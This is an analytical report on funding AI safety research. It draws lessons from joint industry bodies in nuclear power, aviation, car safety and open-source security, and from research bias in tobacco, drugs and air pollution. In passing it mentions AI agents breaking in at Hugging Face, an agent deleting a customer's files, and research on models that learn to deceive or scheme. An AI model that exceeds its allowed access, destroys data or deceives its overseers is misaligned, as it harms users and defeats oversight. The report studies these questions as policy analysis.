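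Each EPRI member paid dues under a fixed formula that took account of its customers, generating capacity and revenue, and could then use all the results. At EPRI's peak, its members owned about 90% of American generating capacity. Paying was fairly easy for utilities because state regulators let them recover research costs from their customers. Each utility also had a monopoly in its own area, so one in Ohio lost nothing when one in Texas used the same discovery.

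Then the monopolies began to end, as a 1992 law encouraged competition in wholesale electricity and states made plans to let customers choose a supplier. Utilities cut their contributions to EPRI before most customers had that choice. GAO's *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998), testimony from Congress's audit office, reports that contributions fell from $424 million in 1994 to $300 million in 1996, a drop of 29%. Only 12 of the 80 companies that GAO contacted had left EPRI, while most stayed in and paid less.

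The utilities' spending on all electricity research fell by about a third from 1993 to 1996, and they moved much of what remained into private projects with a quick return. Basic research was cut most, falling by two thirds across the electric and gas industry between 1995 and 1996, according to *Research Support for the Power Industry* in Issues in Science and Technology. Competition may not explain all of this. Cohen and Sanyal, two economists who studied the decline across all the major investor-owned utilities, also looked at political constraints and each company's finances. But the utilities' research managers told GAO that they were cutting costs to prepare for competition.

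EPRI survived by letting each member company choose which projects to pay for. Companies could not see the results of projects they had not paid for. Only about 10% of members still supported most of the programme. EPRI's managers knew that no company would choose risky, long-term work, so the board reserved about 12% of the budget for it. The advantage of this system was that a company is more likely to use the results of a project it has chosen and paid for. Use had been low in some areas in the 1980s, when companies put only about 10% of the results to wide use within three to five years.

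Some managers and officials proposed a small charge on all electricity entering the grid, so that a company could not undercut its rivals by refusing to pay for research. Many utility managers disliked any new charge but thought this one fairer than the existing dues, which some of their competitors did not pay. The proposed charge resembled the tax that the industry had founded EPRI to avoid. The gas industry's research institute already depended on a similar charge, and had lost income because pipeline companies could pay less when competition forced them to discount their rates.

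The government did not make up the shortfall. The Department of Energy's own spending on electricity research fell by about 30% between 1995 and 1998, mainly because Congress wanted to reduce the federal budget.

Protected markets made it easy for utilities to pay for EPRI, but AI labs have never had such markets. Even with that protection, utilities spent only about 0.3% of their revenue on research of every kind. The same share for a lab with $10 billion in revenue would be $30 million a year, about three times the entire AI Safety Fund.

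### Why nuclear plants accept INPO's inspections

Another joint body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had some of the same member companies, and competition did not break it up. The owners of American nuclear plants formed it nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, according to industry testimony to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee. Its first chairman called each plant operator a hostage of the others.

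INPO inspects plants and spreads lessons among them. The accident had shown how badly the industry needed to share lessons. In 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made a similar mistake, but nobody had warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, called INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, partly because insurers refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Devanney, a blogger who considers INPO much more effective than the NRC, wrote that a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure.

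Devanney also argued that American liability law had made reactor owners insure one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, private insurers pay for the damage from an accident up to a limit, and every reactor owner pays a share of anything beyond it. At the time of Three Mile Island, the private insurers had $140 million available, according to the NRC, and the claims never used it up. An owner's share would have been at most $5 million per reactor, which seems too little to explain an industry-wide inspection service. The owners had much more to lose if the government closed their plants.

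Utilities also took INPO's criticism more seriously because of the regulator, the NRC. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had complained about the plant's management for years with little effect. It then sent the company another harsh assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. The NRC also relies on INPO to oversee training in operations and maintenance, which gives utilities another reason to stay in INPO.

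Researchers at MIT modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so the inspections can save a plant money. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), he gave the utilities' own staff most of the credit for the industry's improvement.

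The absence of another American meltdown since 1979 is weak evidence that INPO improved safety. If Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year was right, a fleet of 100 reactors had about a 79% chance of getting through the next 47 years without a meltdown, even if safety never improved. The NRC also tightened its rules after the 1979 accident, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from INPO.

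New nuclear companies are less keen to join INPO. In April 2026, only one of the nine taking part in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo, which Sam Altman of OpenAI has backed, hoped to join within the year, and others said they might. Many of these companies have never built a reactor, so they have not seen the savings. The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and Nieh has defended this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If the newcomers stay out of INPO, the NRC will be relying on a safety system that does not include them.

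### Aviation's 80% target

In 1996 two American airliner crashes killed 340 people, and a White House commission then told the industry and its regulators to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. The airlines had their own reason to act. Bozin wrote in *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* that the world's accident rate had been flat for a decade while Boeing expected the number of large jets to nearly double by 2016. If the accident rate stayed the same, an airline somewhere would lose a plane almost every week.

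In January 1997, the American airlines' trade association, Boeing and the main pilots' union started a joint safety group. They left the government out at first so they could agree on priorities among themselves, then merged their work with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s in 1998. The combined group, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), has one co-chair from industry and one from government.

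At CAST, one team of experts studied the reports on all accidents of a certain kind, such as those in which pilots flew a working plane into a hillside, and identified what might have prevented them. Another team then chose the most practical remedies and planned how to introduce them. The problems that the FAA's programme covered accounted for over three quarters of fatal commercial accidents from 1988 to 1997, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety*.

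CAST later also used data from ordinary flights. Pilots were learning to ignore an alarm that warns of nearby ground, because it sometimes went off when there was no danger. Analysts combined data that airlines volunteered and found the cause of the false alarms, and CAST developed two remedies that reduced them. A single airline might have seen too few cases to find the pattern.

CAST's members mostly contribute staff and data, and airlines pay to make the changes on their own planes. The government paid for much of the research behind those changes. According to the National Academies, NASA does long-term work, the FAA studies pressing problems, and companies do research for their own products. NASA joined the effort with a plan for a $500 million safety programme (NASA, 1998), but FlightGlobal reported that the money came from other NASA projects, so total research spending did not rise.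 By about 2001 the programme cost roughly $80 million a year, according to *Aviation Safety Research Is Alive at NASA*, an article from the pilots' union ALPA.

Airlines adopt CAST's remedies voluntarily, but the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) explained that an inspector may monitor an airline more closely if it has not considered a risk that CAST identified. Since 2018, every scheduled American airline has also had to run a formal system for finding and managing risks.

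#### Did the target work?

The industry fell somewhat short of the target. When the ten years ended in September 2007, the fatal accident rate was about 65% lower, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007). The actual fall may have been smaller, since the newspaper's rounded rates went from one fatal accident in nearly 2 million departures to one in 4.5 million, which is closer to a 56% fall. The FAA reports that the risk of death, a different measure, fell 83% from 1998 to 2008, and it credits new aircraft and regulations as well as CAST.

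Rare disasters make such figures vary widely from year to year. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* lists 380 deaths in 1996, one in 1998, 531 in 2001 (the year of the 11 September attacks), three in 2008 and 52 in 2009. A comparison that ends in 2008 therefore looks better than one that ends in 2009. Longer periods are more reliable. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, American airlines had 71 fatal accidents from 1983 to 2000, or about 3.9 a year, and 23 from 2001 to 2017, or about 1.4 a year.

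Flying was also getting safer long before CAST. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) describes a study that found the risk of dying on a passenger flight had roughly halved every decade for 50 years. The table uses the study's worldwide figures, which the Flight Safety Foundation published.

| Period | Risk of dying on a flight | Fall since the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 to 1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
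| 1978 to 1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 53% |
| 1988 to 1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 42% |
| 1998 to 2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 52% |
| 2008 to 2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 66% |
| 2018 to 2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 42% |

If the old trend had continued, the risk would have halved in ten years anyway. The American results were better than that, so CAST may well have helped, but it can't be credited with the whole fall.

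Sharing data also does little good if nobody acts on it. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB's investigation report, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, put much of the blame on the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and not acted on recommendations to reduce the danger. It also listed the lack of effective data sharing among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor.

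The American airlines' record doesn't include the 346 people killed when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019, even though Boeing was a founding member of the group that became CAST. The FAA had also let the company do part of the safety approval itself.

### Crash tests that insurers pay for

Carmakers have a poor record of joint safety work. In 1969 the government accused them of using joint research to delay pollution controls. People outside the car companies did much of the useful crash research.

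In 1966, Congress gave the federal government power to set car safety standards, after years of rising road deaths and a scandal over General Motors' treatment of the safety campaigner Ralph Nader. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has since used tax money to study crashes, and has published crash-test results for car buyers since the late 1970s.

American car insurers pay for a rival set of tests. They founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and ten years later hired William Haddon, the first head of the federal safety agency, to turn it into a research organisation. Insurers save money when a crash does less damage, and the Institute doesn't depend on the companies whose cars it tests.

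The two programmes have found different faults. In the government's main frontal test, the whole front of the car hits a flat wall. In 1995 the Institute began crashing cars with only 40% of the front hitting the barrier, which is harder on the structure. In 2012 it began testing with 25%, to imitate a car clipping a tree or pole. The first 11 models tested this way were all from expensive brands, but only three earned a "good" or "acceptable" rating, and carmakers began to redesign their cars to pass.

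According to the Institute's own research, a driver in a car rated good in the 1995 test is 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in one rated poor. Insurers' research has also led to regulation. In 2006 the Institute reported that electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, could prevent a large share of fatal crashes. A year later NHTSA required it on all new cars from the 2012 model year.

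In 2016, the Institute and NHTSA also obtained a voluntary promise from 20 carmakers to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all their new cars by September 2022. All 20 had done so by the end of 2023. Anyone could check whether a new car had the braking system, and the Institute was already rating these systems. A promise by AI labs to do more safety research would be much harder to check.

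The US road death rate fell from about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to 1.1 in 2014. Seat belt laws, action against drunk driving and better emergency medicine all helped, so crash research can explain only part of the decline. NHTSA has estimated that vehicle safety technology saved more than 600,000 lives from 1960 to 2012, over half of them through seat belts.

People outside the car have done worse, with American pedestrian deaths rising by about 80% between 2009 and 2022. Buyers who choose a car for its crash rating are mainly protecting the people inside, and the Institute only began rating automatic braking for pedestrians in 2019. Similarly, AI customers may care more about whether a model leaks their data than whether it helps someone attack a stranger.

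Regulators have tried to apply methods from one industry to another. For example, NHTSA (2016) presented CAST and aviation's voluntary reporting programmes as lessons for car safety. But car crashes are much more common than airliner crashes, so carmakers and insurers already had plenty of data to learn from.

### The fund that followed Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts web traffic. In early 2014 much of the internet depended on it, and companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars were free riding on the work of a few programmers. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) reports that the project had no full-time developers and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

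On 7 April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers steal the secret keys protecting a website's traffic. It exposed between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted sites. Within three weeks a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, had each pledged $100,000 a year for three years to a shared fund (Los Angeles Times, *After Heartbleed, tech giants team up to fund open-source projects*, 2014). More companies joined in May, bringing the total to $5.4 million (InternetNews, *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million*), or $1.8 million a year.

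The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports free software, managed the fund. It announced that a committee of the paying companies would choose the projects, with advice from outside experts such as the security writer Bruce Schneier (Linux Foundation, 2014). OpenSSL was among the first projects to get money. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an independent audit of the OpenSSL code, and donations paid for two more developers.

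Walden found that the number of code changes per month more than tripled. The developers deleted old code, wrote more tests and began to review each other's work. They also found many more flaws.

| | Before Heartbleed | 2014 to 2016 | 2017 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported per year | 4 | 30 | 7 |
| Average severity, out of 10 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

All but five of the 91 flaws from the middle period were in code written before Heartbleed. Walden concluded that a short list of known flaws may mean only that nobody is looking. The same caution applies to an AI model with a clean record, because a lab that tests more will probably report more problems and may still be safer than one that reports none.

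The fund was only partly responsible for the improvement. OpenSSL had 51 contributors before Heartbleed and 554 afterwards, but most of the newcomers made a single change, and publicity probably attracted many of them. Google also made its own version of the software, so it could have protected itself without repairing everyone else's. Even so, few safety funds have been followed by such a clear improvement for so little money.

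The repair did not reach every neglected program. In December 2021 a severe flaw turned up in Log4j, another free program that volunteers maintained and companies worldwide used.

Frontier labs now pay into a successor. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to AWS, Amazon gave $2.5 million, a fifth of the total. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* groups the donors into five companies, so they may have paid equal shares. The total is larger than the $10 million the AI Safety Fund advertises, but it mainly helps people repair ordinary software, and little or none of it will pay for research on the dangers of AI models themselves.

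AI created much of the need for companies to work together on open-source security. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenSSL's developers were getting about 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from nine. In June the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, in which rivals including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google fix flaws together before attackers can use them. Each member has to lend one to ten engineers and pay a fee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (2026). This makes it harder for members to free ride, although outsiders still get the fixes for free. At least five such coalitions started within about two months, so companies may be duplicating some of the work they meant to share.

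### How far AI resembles these industries

| Case | What prompted it | Who paid | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study and LOFT | Larger reactors and untested cooling systems | Taxpayers | Better knowledge, but Three Mile Island came before most people used it |
| EPRI | The threat of a federal tax | Utilities, and through them their customers | No clear measure, because safety was only part of its work |
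| INPO | Three Mile Island | Nuclear plant owners | Fewer unexpected shutdowns, while regulation also tightened |
| CAST and NASA's programme | Two crashes in 1996 and growing air traffic | Airlines, manufacturers and taxpayers | Fatal accidents fell faster than the earlier trend |
| Crash tests | Road deaths and insurance claims | Taxpayers and insurers | Fewer deaths in cars, for several reasons at once |
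| Heartbleed fund | One severe flaw | Technology companies | Clear improvement in one program |

It is hard to isolate the effect of the research in these cases because governments changed the rules and technology improved while it was going on, and we can't compare the 1980s with and without INPO. The cases are also well known partly because something worked, and historians would be less likely to study a joint fund that quietly failed.

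AI resembles nuclear power most in its politics, since there are few companies and a disaster at one could lead governments to restrict the others. A handful of labs should find it easier to watch one another than the dozens of utilities that formed INPO did. But a nuclear plant stays in one place and changes little between inspections two years apart, while a lab may replace its main model several times in that period. Planning for LOFT began in the early 1960s and its first nuclear test came in 1978, which would be far too slow for AI.

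Aviation's methods depend on accident records that AI doesn't have. CAST could start with decades of crashes whose causes investigators had already established. AI labs have a growing list of smaller incidents, such as the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, that they could analyse the same way. For disasters that have never happened, they would have to estimate the risk from chains of possible failures, as Rasmussen did, and his experience suggests they would be too confident in their estimates.

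Insurers face the same lack of data. They can estimate a car's risk from millions of claims, and most crashes harm only a few people. An engineered virus could spread around the world and cause more damage than any insurer could pay for. Insurance may still work for ordinary AI failures, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files, and insurers might pay for research on those.

Open-source security is the closest match in speed and in the companies involved. It also shows that rivals find it easy to jointly fund software they all depend on and none of them sells. Some tests for dangerous abilities fit that description. EPRI's experience suggests that competing companies would take research that improves their own products out of a shared budget.

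If AI labs behave as these companies did, a voluntary fund with open results will probably attract small sums, mostly after a scare, and members will pay less when competition gets harder. Larger and steadier payments are more likely if a lab would lose something by staying out, as a nuclear plant would lose its insurance. Expensive work on the scale of LOFT that leads to no product would probably still need taxpayers. These expectations are reasonable for planning, but they are not findings, because there are so few cases and so many things changed at once.

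## Who picks the questions, and how funding biases findings

A company that pays for research can influence the findings without altering any data. It might never fund a study that would embarrass it, or might stop funding a team that did one. The table lists five decisions that give a funder this influence, each with a hypothetical AI example.

| Decision | How a lab could use it | What would make that harder |
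|---|---|---|
| Topics | Pay for tests of biological misuse, but not for studies of whether its chatbot makes people dependent on it | People outside the industry write the call for proposals |
| Grantees | Prefer applicants who have been friendly to the company | Reviewers whom the donors did not choose, and who declare their conflicts of interest |
| Access to models and data | Offer only released models, or close a critic's account | A written right of access that a bad result cannot end |
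| Publication | Insist on approving the paper, or delay it until a newer model is out | A right to publish after a short check for dangerous details |
| Renewal | Drop a team whose last paper was awkward | Longer grants, with outsiders deciding on renewal |

A funder's choice of topics is the easiest of these to see. In August 2026 OpenAI chose 14 outside projects from more than 400 proposals on two questions it had set: how AI can broaden economic opportunity, and how societies can become more resilient as AI advances. One team, at Yonsei University in South Korea, will use AI to study how well the country's legislature oversees the government. The project may be a good one, but it is unlikely to produce findings unfavorable to OpenAI. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026), the company is giving the teams $1 million in cash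 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. The teams can't use the credits to study a competitor's model.

The influence of funding renewal is the hardest to observe because it can affect researchers without anyone saying anything. OpenAI also pays outside researchers through a safety fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027, with OpenAI staff as mentors. A fellow whose stipend is about to end, and who might want a job at the company, has a reason to be tactful when criticizing it.

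### The tobacco companies' research committee

In the early 1950s, studies linking smoking to lung cancer began to alarm smokers. The heads of the largest American cigarette companies met with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton to plan a response. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John W. Hill, who ran the firm, convinced them that funding science was better than shunning it, because they could use research to sow doubt.

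The tobacco companies announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in January 1954, in an advertisement that ran in 448 newspapers. The advertisement promised joint funding on top of what each company already spent, a scientific director "of unimpeachable integrity and national repute", and an advisory board of scientists with no stake in cigarettes (Tobacco Industry Research Committee, 1954). A pooled AI fund could make almost the same promises today. But according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton ran the committee, whose offices were one floor below the firm's in the Empire State Building.

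The companies picked the first advisory board and included nobody known to believe that cigarettes cause disease. Clarence Cook Little, the scientific director and a respected cancer researcher, testified in a 1960 court case that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that it caused cancer. His reasoning was circular, since studying the smoke was one way to find out whether it did. In a 1989 survey of scientists with grants from the committee, only one in six said their work had anything to do with the link between smoking and health. Meanwhile, the companies told the public that they were spending millions to find the truth.

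Harmon McAllister, former scientific director of the committee, which was later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, defended it as a witness for the tobacco companies in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*. From 1954 to 1999, the council spent about $317 million on research and gave 1,335 grants to about 1,200 scientists, who produced at least 6,400 publications, many in leading journals. The board rated the grant applications, and the director followed its advice closely. The council also spent nearly $12 million, from about 1970 to 1981, on experiments in which mice inhaled cigarette smoke.

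McAllister had worked for the council for 21 years and was still its paid consultant, but there is little reason to doubt these numbers, which are compatible with the case against the council. The mouse experiments took less than 4% of the money and began 16 years after the advertisement. Most of the other research may have been sound, but even good research on how cells divide doesn't help a smoker decide whether to quit, and the council did not need to falsify anything as long as it mostly funded questions like that.

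The $317 million also excludes the council's "special projects". Judge Gladys Kessler examined these projects, and the lawyers' role in them, in the federal government's case against the companies, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006). She found that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers. A 1998 legal settlement had already dissolved the council, and Kessler barred the companies from recreating it in any form, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. The historian Brandt (2012) argued in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* that the whole strategy depended on giving university scientists a conflict of interest.

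The leaders of AI labs, unlike those of the tobacco companies, say publicly that their products could be very dangerous. No comparable evidence has emerged that an AI lab has used a research fund to create doubt. Still, the tobacco case shows that pooling money from several donors does not prevent bias when they all want the same answer. A fund backed by several AI labs is less likely than one backed by a single lab to favour a particular company's model, but the labs may all prefer research that suggests models are safe enough to sell.

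### What drug trials show about sponsors

The best statistical evidence on funding and findings comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared studies paid for by drug and medical device makers with studies that had other sponsors. Cochrane, an organisation known for careful reviews of medical evidence, published it. The 75 papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

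The table gives the main results as risk ratios. A ratio of 1 means that both groups of studies had a given feature equally often, and 1.27 means that industry-sponsored studies had it 27% more often.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product appeared to work | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| The findings on harm were favourable | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
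| The overall conclusion was favourable | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| The conclusion agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| The blinding was satisfactory | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

The first ratio implies that if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 industry studies would. The evidence on harm is too limited to show whether industry and independent studies differ. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for whether products worked and low for conclusions.

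The industry studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment). The bias must therefore come from something the checks miss. It may come from how the sponsor frames the question, designs the study, analyses the data or describes the results, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). For example, a company could test its new painkiller against a weak dose of an old one in an otherwise excellent trial. Similarly, an AI lab could fund a rigorous test of its safeguards that uses only last year's jailbreaks.

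The review can't show how biased AI safety research is, or even that it is biased. It contains no AI studies, and most of the trials had a sponsor with a product to sell, whereas a pooled fund might pay a mathematician to work on learning theory, where it is hard to say what a "favourable" result would be. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that much less is known about how industry money affects basic science. Drug companies may also run expensive trials mainly for drugs they already expect to work, which would produce some of the gap without any bias.

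Mixed funding may reduce bias somewhat. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 prominent trials with industry funding. Among those with only industry funding, 92% favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that also had other funders. This is mildly encouraging for the AI Safety Fund, whose donors include philanthropists. But 80% is still high, and companies may fund trials alone when they are most confident of a good result, which would also explain the gap.

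### The Health Effects Institute

The US government had accused American carmakers of using joint research to delay pollution controls. The carmakers later helped pay for the Health Effects Institute, one of the most respected examples of independent research. In 1978 and 1979, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the industry's chief executives looked for a way to produce science that both sides could trust. The institute opened in 1980 to study how vehicle emissions affect health, and the EPA and vehicle makers both pay for its core budget. By 1986, 24 manufacturers were contributing, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards*.

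The Health Effects Institute describes its governance as follows:

- the EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of the board
- the board appoints a research committee without needing the sponsors' approval, and this committee selects projects through open competition
- the board also appoints a separate committee to review the finished work
- the institute publishes every result, positive or negative, with the review committee's commentary.

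The sponsors therefore have their say when the board is formed, long before anyone knows what a study will find. The people who chose a project also don't judge whether it succeeded.

The institute's hardest test came when the EPA, Congress and industry all asked it to reanalyse two studies of air pollution. For one, *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities*, Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. They reported that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one, after allowing for smoking and other risks. The other study, from the American Cancer Society, had a similar finding. Both were central to a 1997 debate over national limits on fine particles in the air, in which industry disputed the science.

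Another team did the work in two steps, described in *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* by Krewski, Burnett and colleagues. First they checked a sample of the original data against the records and tried to reproduce the numbers. They found some missing observations and added 928 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year) and 14 deaths. This was less than 1% of the total, and the 26% difference remained. Then they tried other statistical methods to see whether the result depended on the original researchers' choices. The result held up, although the vehicle makers that helped fund the institute would have been better off if it had not.

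The reanalysis is stronger evidence of the institute's independence than a promise, because the finding went against the interests of some of its sponsors. But one case does not prove that the institute is always independent. The arrangement probably worked partly because the sponsors had opposing interests, so either the EPA or the carmakers would have objected if the institute had favoured the other. The AI Safety Fund's corporate donors are all on the same side, and it is unclear how much the philanthropists could balance them.

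The institute was also slow. After six years it had finished only four projects, with 49 under way, according to GAO. The reanalysis came out in 2000, three years after the debate that prompted it, and most AI models don't stay in use that long. Some of the safeguards should still transfer to AI, since appointing independent reviewers takes no extra time. The institute has already extended its approach to oil and gas production through HEI Energy, which promises in *Our mission* to have committees vetted for bias and a board with no ties to the sponsors.

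### The AI Safety Fund and research on children

The AI Safety Fund has moved away from this kind of governance. An outside consultancy ran it until 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the fund's corporate donors, has managed it since. The Forum wrote that the second group of grantees had passed a "rigorous review process", but its announcement did not name the reviewers or describe any rules on conflicts of interest. Applications had closed months before the change in management, so the consultancy's advisers may have done much of the judging.

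The projects do not look slanted, because a good detector of scheming, or a measurement of how easily attackers defeat a model's safeguards, could embarrass any of the donors. The remaining money, which the Forum plans to spend on "urgent bottlenecks", is a greater concern. A lab might think the most urgent bottleneck is the lack of a quick test before release, while a critic might prefer to study whether such tests can be trusted at all. The Forum could easily address much of this concern by publishing the reviewers' names and their ties to the companies.

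OpenAI attached better terms to the $2 million it committed in November 2026 to a research network on AI and children. The research teams control their own conclusions, and negative findings are to be published, which directly addresses the publication problem. Both terms come from a charter that OpenAI signed, according to its *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. Boursorama's *IA générative* (2026) reports that Anthropic also supports the charter, but that the charter is not binding.

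The other four decisions are less clear. The money will pay for tools to measure AI's risks and benefits for children, a sensible topic but a fairly safe one for the company. EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had not named the teams, set a timetable or explained how the money would be divided. The announcement does not mention renewal.

It also doesn't promise access to data. In September the coalition of governments behind the network had asked AI developers to open their models and data to independent researchers, according to a French presidential statement in El Balad's *إطلاق خارطة طريق لتحالف حقوق الطفل وحمايته في عصر الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Researchers need this access because the companies hold the records of what children ask chatbots and how the chatbots reply. Without those records, even a team with full control of its conclusions could be unable to produce useful findings.

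OpenAI's grant seems to be part of a larger joint effort. The National's *UAE among dozens of countries to sign AI safety declaration* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and several AI safety organisations would together pledge €8 million for research and tools on AI and child development. This is close to a new pooled fund, though it is unclear whether one body will distribute all the money. If OpenAI's $2 million counts towards the total, the company is paying a little over a fifth.

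In September OpenAI also opened a $5 million call for research on how AI affects teenagers. *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), from the blog SmarterArticles, reports that the scoring criteria included "independence and credibility", defined as the ability to produce trustworthy findings whether or not they favoured AI companies. Applications opened on the day that OpenAI's new version of ChatGPT for teenagers was due to reach its last market. The criterion is good, but OpenAI both funds the research and makes the product that the researchers will study. At the Health Effects Institute, people whom the sponsors did not appoint would have scored the applications.

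### Access to models

Even a researcher with independent funding usually needs a lab's permission to study its models closely. OpenAI's safety fellows, for example, receive credits and computing support but no access to the company's internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). With credits, a researcher can send a model thousands of questions and study the replies, but can't inspect its internal calculations, see its training data, or compare it with the version from before safety training. The company may also change or retire the model before anyone can repeat the experiment.

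The labs reply that outsiders could not do some of this research without the labs' models and computing. OpenAI made this argument when it announced its Alignment Project grant, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The argument is largely correct. University researchers studying how a model learns to deceive during training, for example, would need copies of the model from many stages of training, and only the developer has them.

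This is a good reason for labs to cooperate with researchers, but not to choose the researchers or approve their papers. A lab could set aside a fixed number of places for outside teams and let an independent panel fill them. The lab could still ask for a short delay if a paper revealed a security flaw. The November agreements between OpenAI and four outside evaluators show that deeper access is practical, although OpenAI chose the evaluators.

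Relying on a company's experts can also narrow the questions that researchers ask. In the late 1960s and 1970s the US National Cancer Institute ran a programme to develop a less dangerous cigarette. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, it invited tobacco companies onto the planning committee because they had expertise it lacked and would have to manufacture any new product. These reasons were sensible, and the labs make much the same argument today. But tobacco company staff were unlikely to suggest that the money would do more good helping smokers quit. Experts from AI labs may similarly prefer research on how to release a model safely to research on whether to release it.

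Researchers can avoid the problem by studying open-weight models, which they can examine without a lab's permission. This works well for basic questions about how models behave, but poorly for dangers that appear only in the newest closed systems.

### Political influence on public funders

Government money removes the labs' control over grants, but politicians and lobbyists can influence the same five decisions.

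Industry has influenced which topics public programmes study. In 1971 the US National Institute of Dental Research started a programme on tooth decay, and its leaders were willing to work with the sugar industry while planning it. The programme focused on reducing the harm that sugar does rather than on persuading people to eat less of it. The sugar industry was also connected to the tobacco industry through Robert Hockett, the first scientific director of the sugar companies' research foundation, who joined the tobacco committee in 1954. When the British government renamed its AI safety institute in 2025, it removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's focus.

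Companies can also influence the experts a government consults. When the US Food and Drug Administration commissioned a report on supposedly less harmful tobacco products, Philip Morris contacted the expert committee and argued that it should hear from everyone involved. The committee invited several tobacco companies to share information, and the companies were satisfied with the report, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*. This doesn't show the report was wrong. A committee on AI safety would also have good reasons to hear from the labs, but it could do so in public and hear from their critics too.

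AI research is probably most exposed to politics now at the point of publication. In the early 1990s, the EPA was preparing an assessment of the risks of secondhand smoke. Thomas Bliley, a congressman from Virginia, helped carry out a Philip Morris strategy known as "sand in the gears", which delayed the assessment by two and a half years, according to Landman and Glantz (2009). The EPA never published an accompanying collection of technical papers. The Trump administration intervened more directly in June 2026, when it decided to stop CAISI from publishing its reports on AI models.

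Government agencies are also open to pressure over staff, access to models and funding. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days. American labs share unreleased models voluntarily, so an agency that publishes harsh findings may worry about losing access to the next one. Lawmakers can also punish an agency through its yearly budget without objecting to a particular study.

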